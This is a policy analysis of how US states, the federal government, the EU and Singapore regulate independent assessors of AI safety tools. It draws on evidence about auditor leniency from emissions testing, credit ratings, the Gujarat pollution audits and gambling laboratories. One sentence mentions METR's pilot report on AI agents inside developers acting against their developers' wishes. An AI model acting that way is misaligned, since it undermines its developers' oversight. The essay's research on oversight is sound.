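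The Center for Democracy and Technology has warned that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. That warning partly applies to California, where a company can decide whether to be assessed and choose its assessor. The company then gets a report from a state-designated organization, even though the state has not endorsed the product.

SB 813 defines AI broadly enough to include a classifier, so a guardrail vendor could ask an IVO to assess its product. The vendor could perhaps become an IVO itself. The law's criteria concern independence from "the party being assessed", not from the AI industry, so a vendor might qualify to assess companies that don't buy from it. It would then be judging its competitors' customers, which is awkward even without a financial tie. The agency's criteria could exclude such vendors.

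### Illinois requires audits but does not approve auditors

Illinois took the opposite approach to California and began by requiring audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will presumably have to pay for such audits, both supported the act.

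The duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The duty would not apply to the chatbot operator in the running example unless it also trained such a model.

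The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include publishing and following a plan for catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, in specified ways such as through help with a biological weapon. Since the developer writes the plan, an auditor could find that it fully complies with a weak one. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the plan.

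The developer chooses its auditor, and no public body approves the choice. The law requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of advanced models. If the developer chose badly, the Attorney General could presumably sue it for failing to get a proper audit. The developer faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but the law sets no penalty for an auditor that does poor work.

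The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The independence rules are otherwise weaker than California's, with no express ban on self-review and no waiting period for former employees. If "financial interest" means only ownership, a firm that sold monitoring software to a developer could audit whether the developer had applied its safeguards properly, even if that software was one of them. The audit report must, however, disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit.

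Levi and colleagues, who work at the law firm Skadden, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before their first compulsory one. This is sensible preparation, but the Illinois law would apparently let the same firm run the trial, advise on fixing any problems and then serve as the independent auditor.

The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. These restrictions protect trade secrets and model security, but an auditor without copies may struggle to defend a disputed finding. California, by contrast, requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years.

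Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain the removals as far as those concerns allow. The state also gets a redacted version, so the officials who enforce the law may not see the passages they most need. Outsiders will still learn more than they would under AB 1405.

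Anthropic has proposed a more open review process. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company's June 2026 policy framework would have evaluators publish their own reviews, including their disagreements with the developer, and would generally restrict what they publish only to protect confidential information. The proposal is more notable because Anthropic would itself be reviewed, though the company also has an interest in shaping the rules it expects to face.

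Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies on such audits, sees the Illinois law as a step from disclosure to verification. It also warns clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and suggests that they review how legal privilege applies. That advice is reasonable for developers, but the public gains little from an audit if regulators can't use its findings. How much the law achieves will therefore depend partly on how developers use privilege and redaction.

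The New York State Assembly bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced in July, would add checks by outside firms, called "third party verifiers", to the state's law on advanced models. Like the Illinois law, it concerns large developers, not vendors of safety tools.

### Virginia's licensing plan

Virginia's legislators came closest to including safety vendors in a law on assessors. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), introduced in January, would have required anyone acting as an IVO to get a licence from the state's information technology agency. Applicants would have had to list the risks they planned to check, define an acceptable level for each, and propose measures and targets. The agency could then have licensed an applicant for only the risks its plan handled well. This resembles a scope of accreditation, except that the assessor also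 sets the acceptable level of risk.

Suppose an applicant that wanted to verify chatbots for self-harm risks proposed that their safeguards miss no more than 5% of messages that show a real risk. A rival could propose 10%. The agency would have to decide whether each figure was acceptable, and if it licensed both applicants, chatbot companies could choose the one with the easier standard.

One unusually severe ground for losing a licence required the agency to revoke it if a verified system caused material harm of the type the IVO was meant to prevent, though the agency could let the IVO fix the problem first. At a 5% miss rate, some harm is likely eventually even if the IVO did everything properly. The rule would have discouraged IVOs from approving systems without proper checks, but it might also have driven careful assessors away from systems used by vulnerable people, or led them to define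 the harm narrowly.

The bill defined a "security vendor" as an outside firm engaged by an IVO or developer to evaluate the safety or security of an AI model or application, for example through red teaming (simulated attacks), risk detection or risk mitigation. The bill never used the term again, so a security vendor would have had no duties under it. Risk detection and risk mitigation sound like guardrails, but the definition left out most of the guardrail market. It covered firms that evaluate safety, which a filter does not obviously do, and it didn't mention firms hired by a "deployer", the bill's term for a company that puts someone else's AI into use.

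The companion bill had the same unused definition after a House committee rewrote it in February. The rewritten bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), made verification explicitly voluntary for companies. It also required an IVO to tell the agency about important changes to its plan and gave the agency 180 days to reject them. An IVO could apply a change in the meantime, which would let it respond quickly to new attacks but might leave a bad method in use for six months.

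On 24 February, a substitute text prepared for a Senate committee replaced the licensing plan in HB 797 with a study. SB 384 also became a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to consider whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission must look at the size of the risks, whether anyone can measure them, existing standards, practice in other states and the cost. If it favours a framework, it must also consider licensing and which agency could run it. Its report was due on 1 November 2026.

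The instruction to study measurement first makes sense. The original plan assumed that applicants could supply sound measures and targets for AI risks and that a state technology agency could tell good proposals from bad ones. This is difficult but possible for a self-harm classifier, and much harder for a rare catastrophe, where an assessor has no record of past cases to test against. But the study's terms do not mention security vendors, so the commission could finish without considering the firms that make the tools.

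### Federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Under the draft, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules. Large developers of advanced models would have to hire an IVO twice a year.

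The part on advanced models has since become a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would now be responsible for licensing.

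The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates two kinds of check. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety plan. The auditor would have to be competent and free of financial interests, but would not need a licence. For a very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, a licensed IVO would also assess whether the plan and the safeguards were adequate. The licence therefore applies to the harder job, because judging a plan's adequacy requires an opinion about what could go wrong, while checking compliance is closer to ordinary auditing.

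Under the bill, a developer's precautions are adequate if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the remaining catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An IVO would therefore need to estimate the model's benefits as well as its dangers. The developer knows most about the benefits and has an incentive to exaggerate them. Two honest IVOs could also reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguards.

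To get a licence, an IVO would have to demonstrate independence "from the artificial intelligence industry", a phrase that Virginia's bills also used. A strict reading would exclude a guardrail vendor, because its products are AI, even if it had no tie to the developer under review. The phrase is stricter than California's test but harder to apply, since an IVO whose whole income comes from AI developers is hardly financially independent of the industry. The Under Secretary's regulations would have to specify which vendors count as independent.

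The federal bill also improves on Virginia's severe rule for revoking licences. It would revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified exceeded acceptable risk, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer then failed to make. An IVO could therefore protect its licence by reporting weaknesses. It might list every conceivable one to be safe, though the exception would only help if the recommended repairs were adequate.

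The bill could cover a safety vendor as an IVO's subcontractor. An applicant for an IVO licence would have to name its planned subcontractors and describe their technical qualifications. Before granting the licence, the government would therefore see the qualifications of a company like Dreadnode if the applicant planned to hire it to attack a developer's model, but not if the developer bought the company's software for its own use.

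The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also calls for outside auditors, but it doesn't specify who qualifies. Two companies could therefore both follow the accord while one hires specialists and the other a general consultancy. California's IVO criteria might eventually serve as a reference, but the agency has until January 2028 to write them.

### Singapore and the European Union

Singapore has a programme that accredits AI testers for 12 months at no charge. The short term suits a field in which test methods change quickly. Free accreditation makes entry easier for small firms, although they still have to spend staff time preparing. It also means the accreditor does not depend on fees from the testers it judges, but the testers can still depend on the companies whose systems they test. The programme does not cover guardrail vendors unless they also test AI systems.

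The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mainly regulates AI systems rather than auditors, so it can apply more directly to a safety tool. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and also covers AI in products that already need safety checks. Some of these systems need approval from a notified body, an organisation that an EU country designates to assess products before sale. A notified body must be independent of the system's developer and the developer's competitors. It must not help design, market or use high-risk AI systems, or sell advice that could compromise its judgement. A company that sold high-risk safety software therefore could not be a notified body, even for another company's product.

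Few AI systems will go to a notified body under the Act's own procedure, because developers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses. The main exception is biometric identification and similar technology, but even there a developer can usually choose self-assessment if it has followed official European standards. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing procedure.

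The Act's list of high-risk uses does not cover a self-harm filter on a general chatbot. The list includes a monitor that works as a safety component in an electricity or water system, but the monitor's developer may assess it without outside help. Unlike the American texts, the Act also requires a vendor that supplies tools or components for someone else's high-risk system to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access that the system's developer needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are mostly exempt. A bank that used a guardrail in a credit-scoring system it had developed could rely on this duty to get test results or access from the vendor, although no public body would have approved the vendor.

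The rules on designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025. Under the original timetable, the duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Certificates from notified bodies last up to four years for listed uses and five for products.

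### Regulating auditors and regulating tools

The American texts rely on auditors to notice bad tools. Suppose California began to require audits of companion chatbots. A registered auditor would confirm that the chatbot operator had a protocol for responding to self-harm and that a classifier triggered it. A thorough auditor would then run its own test messages, but a less thorough one could simply cite the vendor's statement that the classifier misses 5% of harmful messages. AB 1405 requires the auditor to disclose gaps in its evidence, but does not require it to measure the miss rate.

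Even a thorough auditor may be unable to examine a vendor's tool fully. The operator can share its own records, but it may have no right to see the vendor's training data or to run thousands of test messages through the vendor's service. The Illinois law requires a developer to provide the materials an auditor reasonably needs, but does not require the same of the developer's suppliers. A rule like the EU's, under which the contract between vendor and customer provides for access, would help without creating a new licence.

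Legislators have some good reasons not to license vendors. The operator decides how to use a classifier, sets its threshold and answers to the users, so it makes sense to hold the operator responsible for the outcome. A licence for "safety vendors" would need a workable definition of the term. Many ordinary software companies include a content filter in their products, and a definition as broad as Virginia's could cover much of the security industry. Licensing might also make a small firm with a better classifier wait months for permission to sell it.

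But auditing each operator separately is an inefficient way to find a fault they all share. If 500 chatbots use the same classifier and it misses indirect hints of suicide, 500 auditors would each have to discover this, most with a small sample. One laboratory could test the product once with several thousand messages and give every operator the result. A legislature could require operators to buy only tools with a recent independent test of the version they use, and let registered auditors check how each operator has installed them, without licensing the vendors.

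Such a rule would combine the product testing that Ofcom considered but left out with the auditor rules that California has adopted. The auditor rules are further along, largely because a legislature can ban self-review in one sentence, while product testing requires test messages that someone still has to collect and label.

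## What happens when the assessed company pays, and what reduces the bias

California and Illinois ban fees that depend on the result of an assessment, but the bans don't cover future work from the same client. An assessor that honestly fails a client may lose years of work, while passing a bad product hurts the assessor only if somebody finds out.

### When leniency pays

Suppose a laboratory tests all of a large vendor's products for $500,000 a year and expects to keep the work for five more years. It has $2.5 million of future fees to lose. It then finds that the vendor's self-harm classifier misses too many messages, and it thinks that an honest failing report would carry a 40% chance of losing the client. If it passes the classifier and a regulator discovers the false pass, it will lose $20 million in fines, damages and other business. Counting only money, leniency pays when:

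q × F > d × P

Here F is the future fees, q is the chance of losing them after an honest fail, P is the penalty for a false pass and d is the chance of being caught. The left side is 0.4 × $2.5 million, or $1 million. The right side reaches $1 million when d is 5%, so leniency is profitable only when d is below that.

A regulator could catch 5% of false passes, the break-even rate, by repeating one test in 20, but only if repeating a falsely passed test always exposed it. It might not, because the laboratory could blame a different result on sampling or on how people labelled the messages. If repeats exposed only half of the false passes they retested, the regulator would have to repeat one test in ten to reach 5%.

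The $20 million penalty is also a generous assumption. A small laboratory that would go bankrupt after losing $3 million can lose no more than that, which raises the break-even point to 33%. A dishonest laboratory can also save money by skipping the work. If it saved $200,000, the gain from a false pass would rise to $1.2 million, and the break-even point with the original penalty would rise to 6%.

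Few people calculate this explicitly, and many would refuse to sign a false report at any price. Others favour a client without noticing. In the laboratory's case, staff who like the vendor might label unclear messages as harmless, and could defend each choice. A heavy penalty does little to reduce a bias that people don't know they have, but someone else repeating the test could reveal it.

### Car inspectors and credit ratings

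Vehicle emissions tests in New York State are a nearly pure case of this problem. The state fixes the price, so garages cannot compete on it, and drivers mostly want to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other stations from 2007 to 2010. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Most stations also sell repairs, so losing a customer could cost them far more than the test fee of $11 to $27.

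Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood. Since only 7% of cars failed, this meant that roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

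The researchers did not observe cheating directly, and stations in crowded areas might differ in other ways, so they looked for places where the effect should disappear if leniency caused it. Stations that tested only the vehicles of their own police force, university or utility had no customers to lose, and the effect did not appear there. It was also close to zero for cars built from 2001 onwards, for which stricter test rules made it harder for mechanics to get a car through by erasing its fault codes. Both results fit leniency better than an innocent explanation.

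In 2010 New York made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of these stations, at least one per station, and revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Fewer than 2% of stations lost a licence that year, even temporarily, and pass rates still rose with competition. A regulator that tries to shorten the queue by accrediting more laboratories to test AI tools might also see pass rates rise, because each new laboratory gives a vendor unhappy with its result another place to go.

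Investors used to pay credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, worth about $51,000 a year in lower interest to an issuer in 1974. The rise occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

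Higher ratings can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the same switch and argued that a contract with the issuer should give the agency more private information. By Bonsall's measures, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors. On this account, S&P's ratings rose partly because the agency knew more. The argument also applies to AI, where a laboratory hired by a vendor may see training data and error logs that an outsider would not.

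Payment for services other than the rating is harder to defend. Indian regulators made rating agencies disclose such income from 2010, and Baghai and Becker (2015), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used the disclosures to compare agencies that rated the same company in the same year. An agency that also sold the company services such as risk consulting rated it 0.3 notches higher on average than the other agencies did, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A− to A. The gap grew with the amount paid. These companies also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, which would not be expected if the agencies had rated them higher simply because they knew them better.

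Complexity seems to make it easier to favour a client. In *Structured debt ratings*, Efing and Hau (2015) found that rating agencies gave better ratings to issuers who brought them more bundles of mortgages and other loans to rate, and that this bias was larger for very complex deals and during the credit boom. Auditing an AI agent leaves at least as much room for judgement as rating a mortgage bond, so a regulator should expect more bias in such an audit than in a count of missed messages.

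### The Gujarat experiment

These studies observed existing markets, but researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat changed how one worked. Since 1996, the state's more polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure what they release into air and water. The auditor visits about three times and sends the report to the factory and the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested different rules for these audits.

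The old system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Yet factories reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, when a full one at a typical textile plant cost around $800, so some auditors evidently skipped the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

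The sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- **Fixed pay.** A central pool paid every auditor about $900 per factory, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
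- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit. The least accurate quarter earned $700 and the next quarter $800, so the average stayed at $900.

The colleges were certified to audit only a more polluting class of factory, so they never competed for these clients.

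Toward the end of the second year the colleges also back-checked factories under the old rules, whose auditors had no warning. Auditors there had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and dust from boilers, they put 93% of factories within the limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. The false readings clustered just under the line, where they would attract little attention:

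| Soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| In the auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| In the back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the gap between 39% and 14% shows that some misreporting remained. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so honest firms choosing the new system cannot explain the improvement.

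About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the legal limit rose only from 57% to about 60%, a difference that chance could explain. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off power and water in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports from an AI laboratory would also do little if the regulator ignored them.

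#### Why the parts cannot be separated

Every factory under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show which changes caused the results. The researchers had too few factories to test each change separately, and they thought some would fail alone. An auditor could take higher pay and still write a false report if nobody checked. Back-checks would be weaker if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients. An assigned auditor on a low fixed fee might have to skip measurements to make a profit.

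There is some evidence about two parts of the new rules, the accuracy bonus and back-checks. The pollution auditors reported had been falling under the new rules, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. That suggests the bonus helped, although other things could have changed at the same time. At factories under the old rules, auditors also became more accurate after a recent back-check of one of their clients, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

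The three-year rotation limit applied to everyone, but false reporting was still widespread under the old rules. This is good evidence that rotation alone is not enough.

Duflo and colleagues estimate the gross cost of the new system at $1,300 per factory and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300, though they call the figures far from definitive. The experiment lasted only two years, and back-checkers might start colluding with auditors in a longer one. The researchers raised the money for the central pool, so they did not test how factories would behave if a regulator made them fund it.

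A self-harm classifier is in some ways easier to back-check than a factory. A factory's pollution varies from day to day, but a second laboratory that runs the same version of a classifier on the same messages should get almost the same scores. It can then relabel the messages to see whether the first laboratory's labels favoured the vendor. Human-led audits are harder to back-check because two competent auditors may ask different questions and honestly disagree.

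### Conflicts among AI assessors

A few rich companies develop the most advanced AI models. An assessor specialising in these models may have five possible clients, and losing one could cost it a fifth of its income. That makes F in the formula large relative to the firm, and a small firm's size also limits how large P can be. A big accountancy firm depends less on any one client and has a more valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that a market with a few large auditors may encourage better work even when clients pay, but they add that recent American history suggests reputation alone is not enough.

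A developer can withhold access to its models as well as money. METR, a non-profit that studies what advanced AI models can do without human help, is funded by donations. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR had not accepted payment from leading AI companies for running evaluations. The companies do give it free access to their models, both for particular evaluations and for its wider research. METR's *Why donate?* describes independent funding as part of how it keeps its research accurate.

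An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need fees from the companies it assesses, but it still needs them to give it access. METR acknowledged this early on in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which called for outside evaluators to have formal access commitments and said METR did not yet have any. Since then, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have taken part in METR's pilot report on the risk of AI agents inside those companies acting against their developers' wishes. If one of them disliked a finding, it could decline to take part next time without breaking a contract. METR publishes a policy on conflicts of interest and says it discloses any it can't remove, which lets readers judge its dependence on access for themselves.

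Developers also decide when to bring in outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as a complement to the companies' own work, to be used "where appropriate". If a company invites assessors only for questions on which it expects to do well, the reports can each be honest but together give too favourable a picture.

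Investors create a less visible tie between an assessor and the company it assesses. In April 2025 Anthropic joined a $50 million funding round for Goodfire, which makes tools for examining the inner workings of AI models. Menlo Ventures, which led the round, is also a large investor in Anthropic. If Goodfire assessed an Anthropic model, a poor result could hurt two of Goodfire's shareholders. The Illinois ban on financial interests would presumably cover Anthropic's direct stake, but it might not cover an investor that owns part of both companies. Nothing suggests that these investments have changed any result.

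Firms that sell guardrails as well as audits resemble the Indian rating agencies that also sold consulting. Such a firm has two reasons to be lenient, since it could lose both the audit and the larger software contract. It may also have a reason to be harsh if it can sell its own guardrail to fix the faults it reports. California's ban on self-review stops a firm from auditing a control it supplied, but not from auditing a client to which it hopes to sell a guardrail later.

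A company that wants a security or AI management certificate can buy compliance software that collects the evidence, and the software seller may also recommend an auditor. If one seller refers 200 customers a year and each pays the auditor $5,000, the auditor depends on that seller for $1 million a year but on any one customer for only $5,000. An auditor who fails too many of these customers may stop getting referrals.

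In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software for security and privacy standards, of preparing auditors' conclusions in advance and relying on audit firms that simply approved them. Delve denied this and said that independent auditors issue the final reports. Whoever is right, a customer who sees only the final report cannot easily tell whether the auditor or the software wrote its conclusions.

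Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary on the White House accord by Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from "being undercut by those who don't". A-LIGN would benefit from rules that drove out cheaper rivals, but the evidence from Gujarat gives the argument some support. Where nobody checked the work, the usual price fell below the cost of doing it.

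### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Companies pay into a common fund | A levy, and staff to run the fund | Whoever controls the fund can shrink it |
| The regulator assigns the assessor | Officials who know what each assessor can do | An assessor with guaranteed work may be careless |
| Rotation | Every new assessor has to learn the system | Leniency can still attract the next client |
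| No other sales to audited clients | Fewer experts are eligible | Sister companies and referral deals |
| Disclosure of payments | Little beyond paperwork | Buyers may not know how to use it |
| Insurers pay | Probably higher premiums | Insurers care only about losses they cover |

Vendors could pay their fees into a common fund, so that none could punish a laboratory by withholding payment. If 40 vendors each paid $50,000 for a yearly test, the fund would collect $2 million. Back-checking one test in five would raise each vendor's bill by a fifth, to $60,000. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund of this kind for leading AI companies, because donations are unpredictable and too small to support a whole field. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum bring its founding members together to provide the first money. That would be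 quick, but those members are among the companies to be assessed, and they could agree to cut the fund after a bad year. A levy set in law would be safer but take longer to set up.

Donors can do more than that proposal implies, at least for one organisation. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. But donors fund what interests them, and few are likely to pay for a yearly retest of an ordinary company's self-harm filter.

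If the regulator assigns the assessor, the assessor doesn't have to please the vendor to get the work. This would also come closer to the strict meaning of "third party" used by Groves and colleagues, who note that in other fields an institution such as a government may appoint the auditor. However, the regulator needs several competent laboratories for each kind of test, and there may be only one that can assess agent monitors in Portuguese. The regulator also becomes partly responsible when the laboratory it picked makes a mistake.

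Assigning assessors does not make them competent or careful. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for good ratings and that agencies inflate ratings to win business, but disputes critics' assumption that ending issuer payment would by itself make ratings accurate. In Gujarat, the randomly assigned auditors also faced back-checks and, later, lower pay for inaccurate work. A regulator that copied only the random assignment would be relying on a measure that the researchers thought was too weak to use alone.

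*Rotation.* The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The same auditor may serve for at most ten consecutive years. That limit is too long to change the calculation much, because an auditor earning $500,000 a year would still expect $4.5 million in future fees during its first year. With a three-year limit, it would expect only $1 million, and at the same 40% risk of losing the client, the break-even chance of detection would fall from 5% to 2%. In the final year, it would have no future fees from that client to lose.

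Shorter terms have a drawback, because a new auditor may spend much of its first year learning how a system works. They also reduce only the incentive to please the current client. An auditor known to be lenient can still expect work from other companies when their auditors rotate out, which may be one reason Gujarat's three-year limit achieved so little.

*Separating sales from audits.* The Digital Services Act also bars an auditor that has sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and the auditor may not sell it such services for 12 months afterwards. American law has restricted what accountants may sell to the companies they audit since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of corporate frauds. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* says this part of the system seems to be working, and contrasts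 it with rating agencies such as Moody's, which in 2015 earned $2.3 billion from ratings and $1.2 billion from other services.

Of the remedies that leave the company paying, a ban on selling other services to the companies being assessed has the best evidence behind it. Baghai and Becker found more favourable ratings and more defaults among companies that bought other services from the agency rating them. In AI, a ban could do considerable harm while skilled people are scarce, because the engineers who build guardrails often know best how to break them, and they could no longer audit their own customers. The ban would also need to cover sister companies and referral payments, or firms would reorganise to avoid it.

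*Disclosure.* An assessor could publish what share of its income each client provides, who its investors are and who gives it free access. This costs little and lets outsiders look for bias. Baghai and Becker could do their study only because of India's disclosure rule. But the agencies in that study favoured their consulting clients even while the rule was in force, so someone still has to act on the bias that disclosure reveals.

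*Payment by insurers.* An insurer that covers a vendor's failures wants to know how often the vendor's product fails. Insurers funded the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894, which tested electrical equipment for fire risk, though manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' funding. AIUC, a start-up launched in 2025, sells insurance for AI agents together with a standard it wrote.

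An insurer has a financial interest in preventing only the losses it covers. If a policy pays at most $1 million and a failure does $10 million of harm, the insurer has little reason to pay for a test that would prevent the other $9 million. Many harms also never become claims. If a classifier misses someone's messages about self-harm, the family may never learn that the chatbot operator used a classifier. Insurance is therefore better suited to losses that businesses notice and sue over, such as leaked files, than to self-harm.

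For product tests, the most defensible approach is probably to pay testers from a levy, have the regulator assign them, and back-check a random sample of their results, since that is close to what worked in Gujarat. Human-led audits are harder to repeat, so regulators would have to rely more on banning auditors from selling anything else to the companies they audit, and on a public record of payments.

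### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that the government set outcomes and license competing private regulators, as in Fathom's model, but that AI companies be required to buy oversight from a regulator of their choice. The government would check the regulators' results and could revoke their licences. Several of the American plans for independent verification organizations resemble this proposal. Gillian Hadfield studies law and economics, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a market would regulate.

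For self-harm classifiers, the government might require that no more than 5% of harmful messages get through. One private regulator might test with invented conversations and another might monitor live traffic, and officials would not have to decide in advance which was better. This approach could suit a technology that changes faster than legislation. But it also lets companies choose their regulators, much as drivers choose garages in New York, so it depends on the government noticing when a regulator wins customers by being lenient.

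*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies how a government should pay private regulators in such a market. It uses evolutionary game theory, which models how companies and regulators copy the strategies that earn the most. In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can backfire, because companies learn how thoroughly each regulator checks and behave accordingly. Companies behave safely under a thorough regulator, so that regulator catches nobody, earns no bounty and has little reason to invest in better methods.

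They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money if the government finds that a regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. In the earlier calculation, losing this payment would add to the penalty for a false pass. The small laboratory with only $3 million to lose would be honest only if the chance of detection exceeded 33%. If it also stood to lose a $1 million reward, that threshold would fall to 25%.

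The model uses no data from real AI regulators, and its recommendation depends on the government being able to discover what a regulator missed. That requires back-checks by public staff or independent laboratories able to repeat the work. A government with that ability could also publish how closely each laboratory's results matched the back-checks and assign more tests to the most accurate. Laboratories would then compete for the regulator's business on accuracy, rather than winning business from vendors through leniency.

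## The record of gambling test laboratories

Makers of slot machines and online games pay private laboratories to test their products for regulators, much as the vendor in the chatbot example pays a laboratory to test its classifier. The gambling laboratories have an easier job because a regulator can define a fair game exactly, but examiners have still missed rigged and predictable games.

### How a game reaches the casino floor

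Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026), only a licensed manufacturer may apply for approval of a new slot machine. The manufacturer sends the machine to a registered laboratory, which examines its random number generator, the program that determines the result of each spin. Gaming Laboratories International (GLI, 2016) does this by reading the source code (the program as programmers wrote it), analysing the output statistically and verifying the software. Nevada also requires the laboratory to confirm that the source code produces the software that will run in the machine, since a manufacturer could otherwise show the laboratory a fair program and install a different one.

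The laboratory signs its report under penalty of perjury. The report lists the product's version number and configuration, any problems the testers found and how the manufacturer fixed them, and any changes the manufacturer did not declare. The chair of the Nevada Gaming Control Board then usually approves or refuses the machine. The chair can also ask for two working machines to take apart, or order a trial of up to 180 days in a casino.

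For each file, the report includes a digital fingerprint, a short string that a standard formula calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single character almost always changes the fingerprint completely. An inspector can later visit a casino, calculate the fingerprint of the installed software and compare it with the one in the report. A match means the casino is running the software the laboratory tested, though it doesn't mean the laboratory tested it well.

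Nevada's default formula, SHA-1, is old, and in 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI created two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. An outsider would still find it extremely hard to match a file someone else wrote, but a dishonest programmer could prepare a matching pair, one to show the laboratory and one to install. The chair may approve another method, and stronger formulas are available for free.

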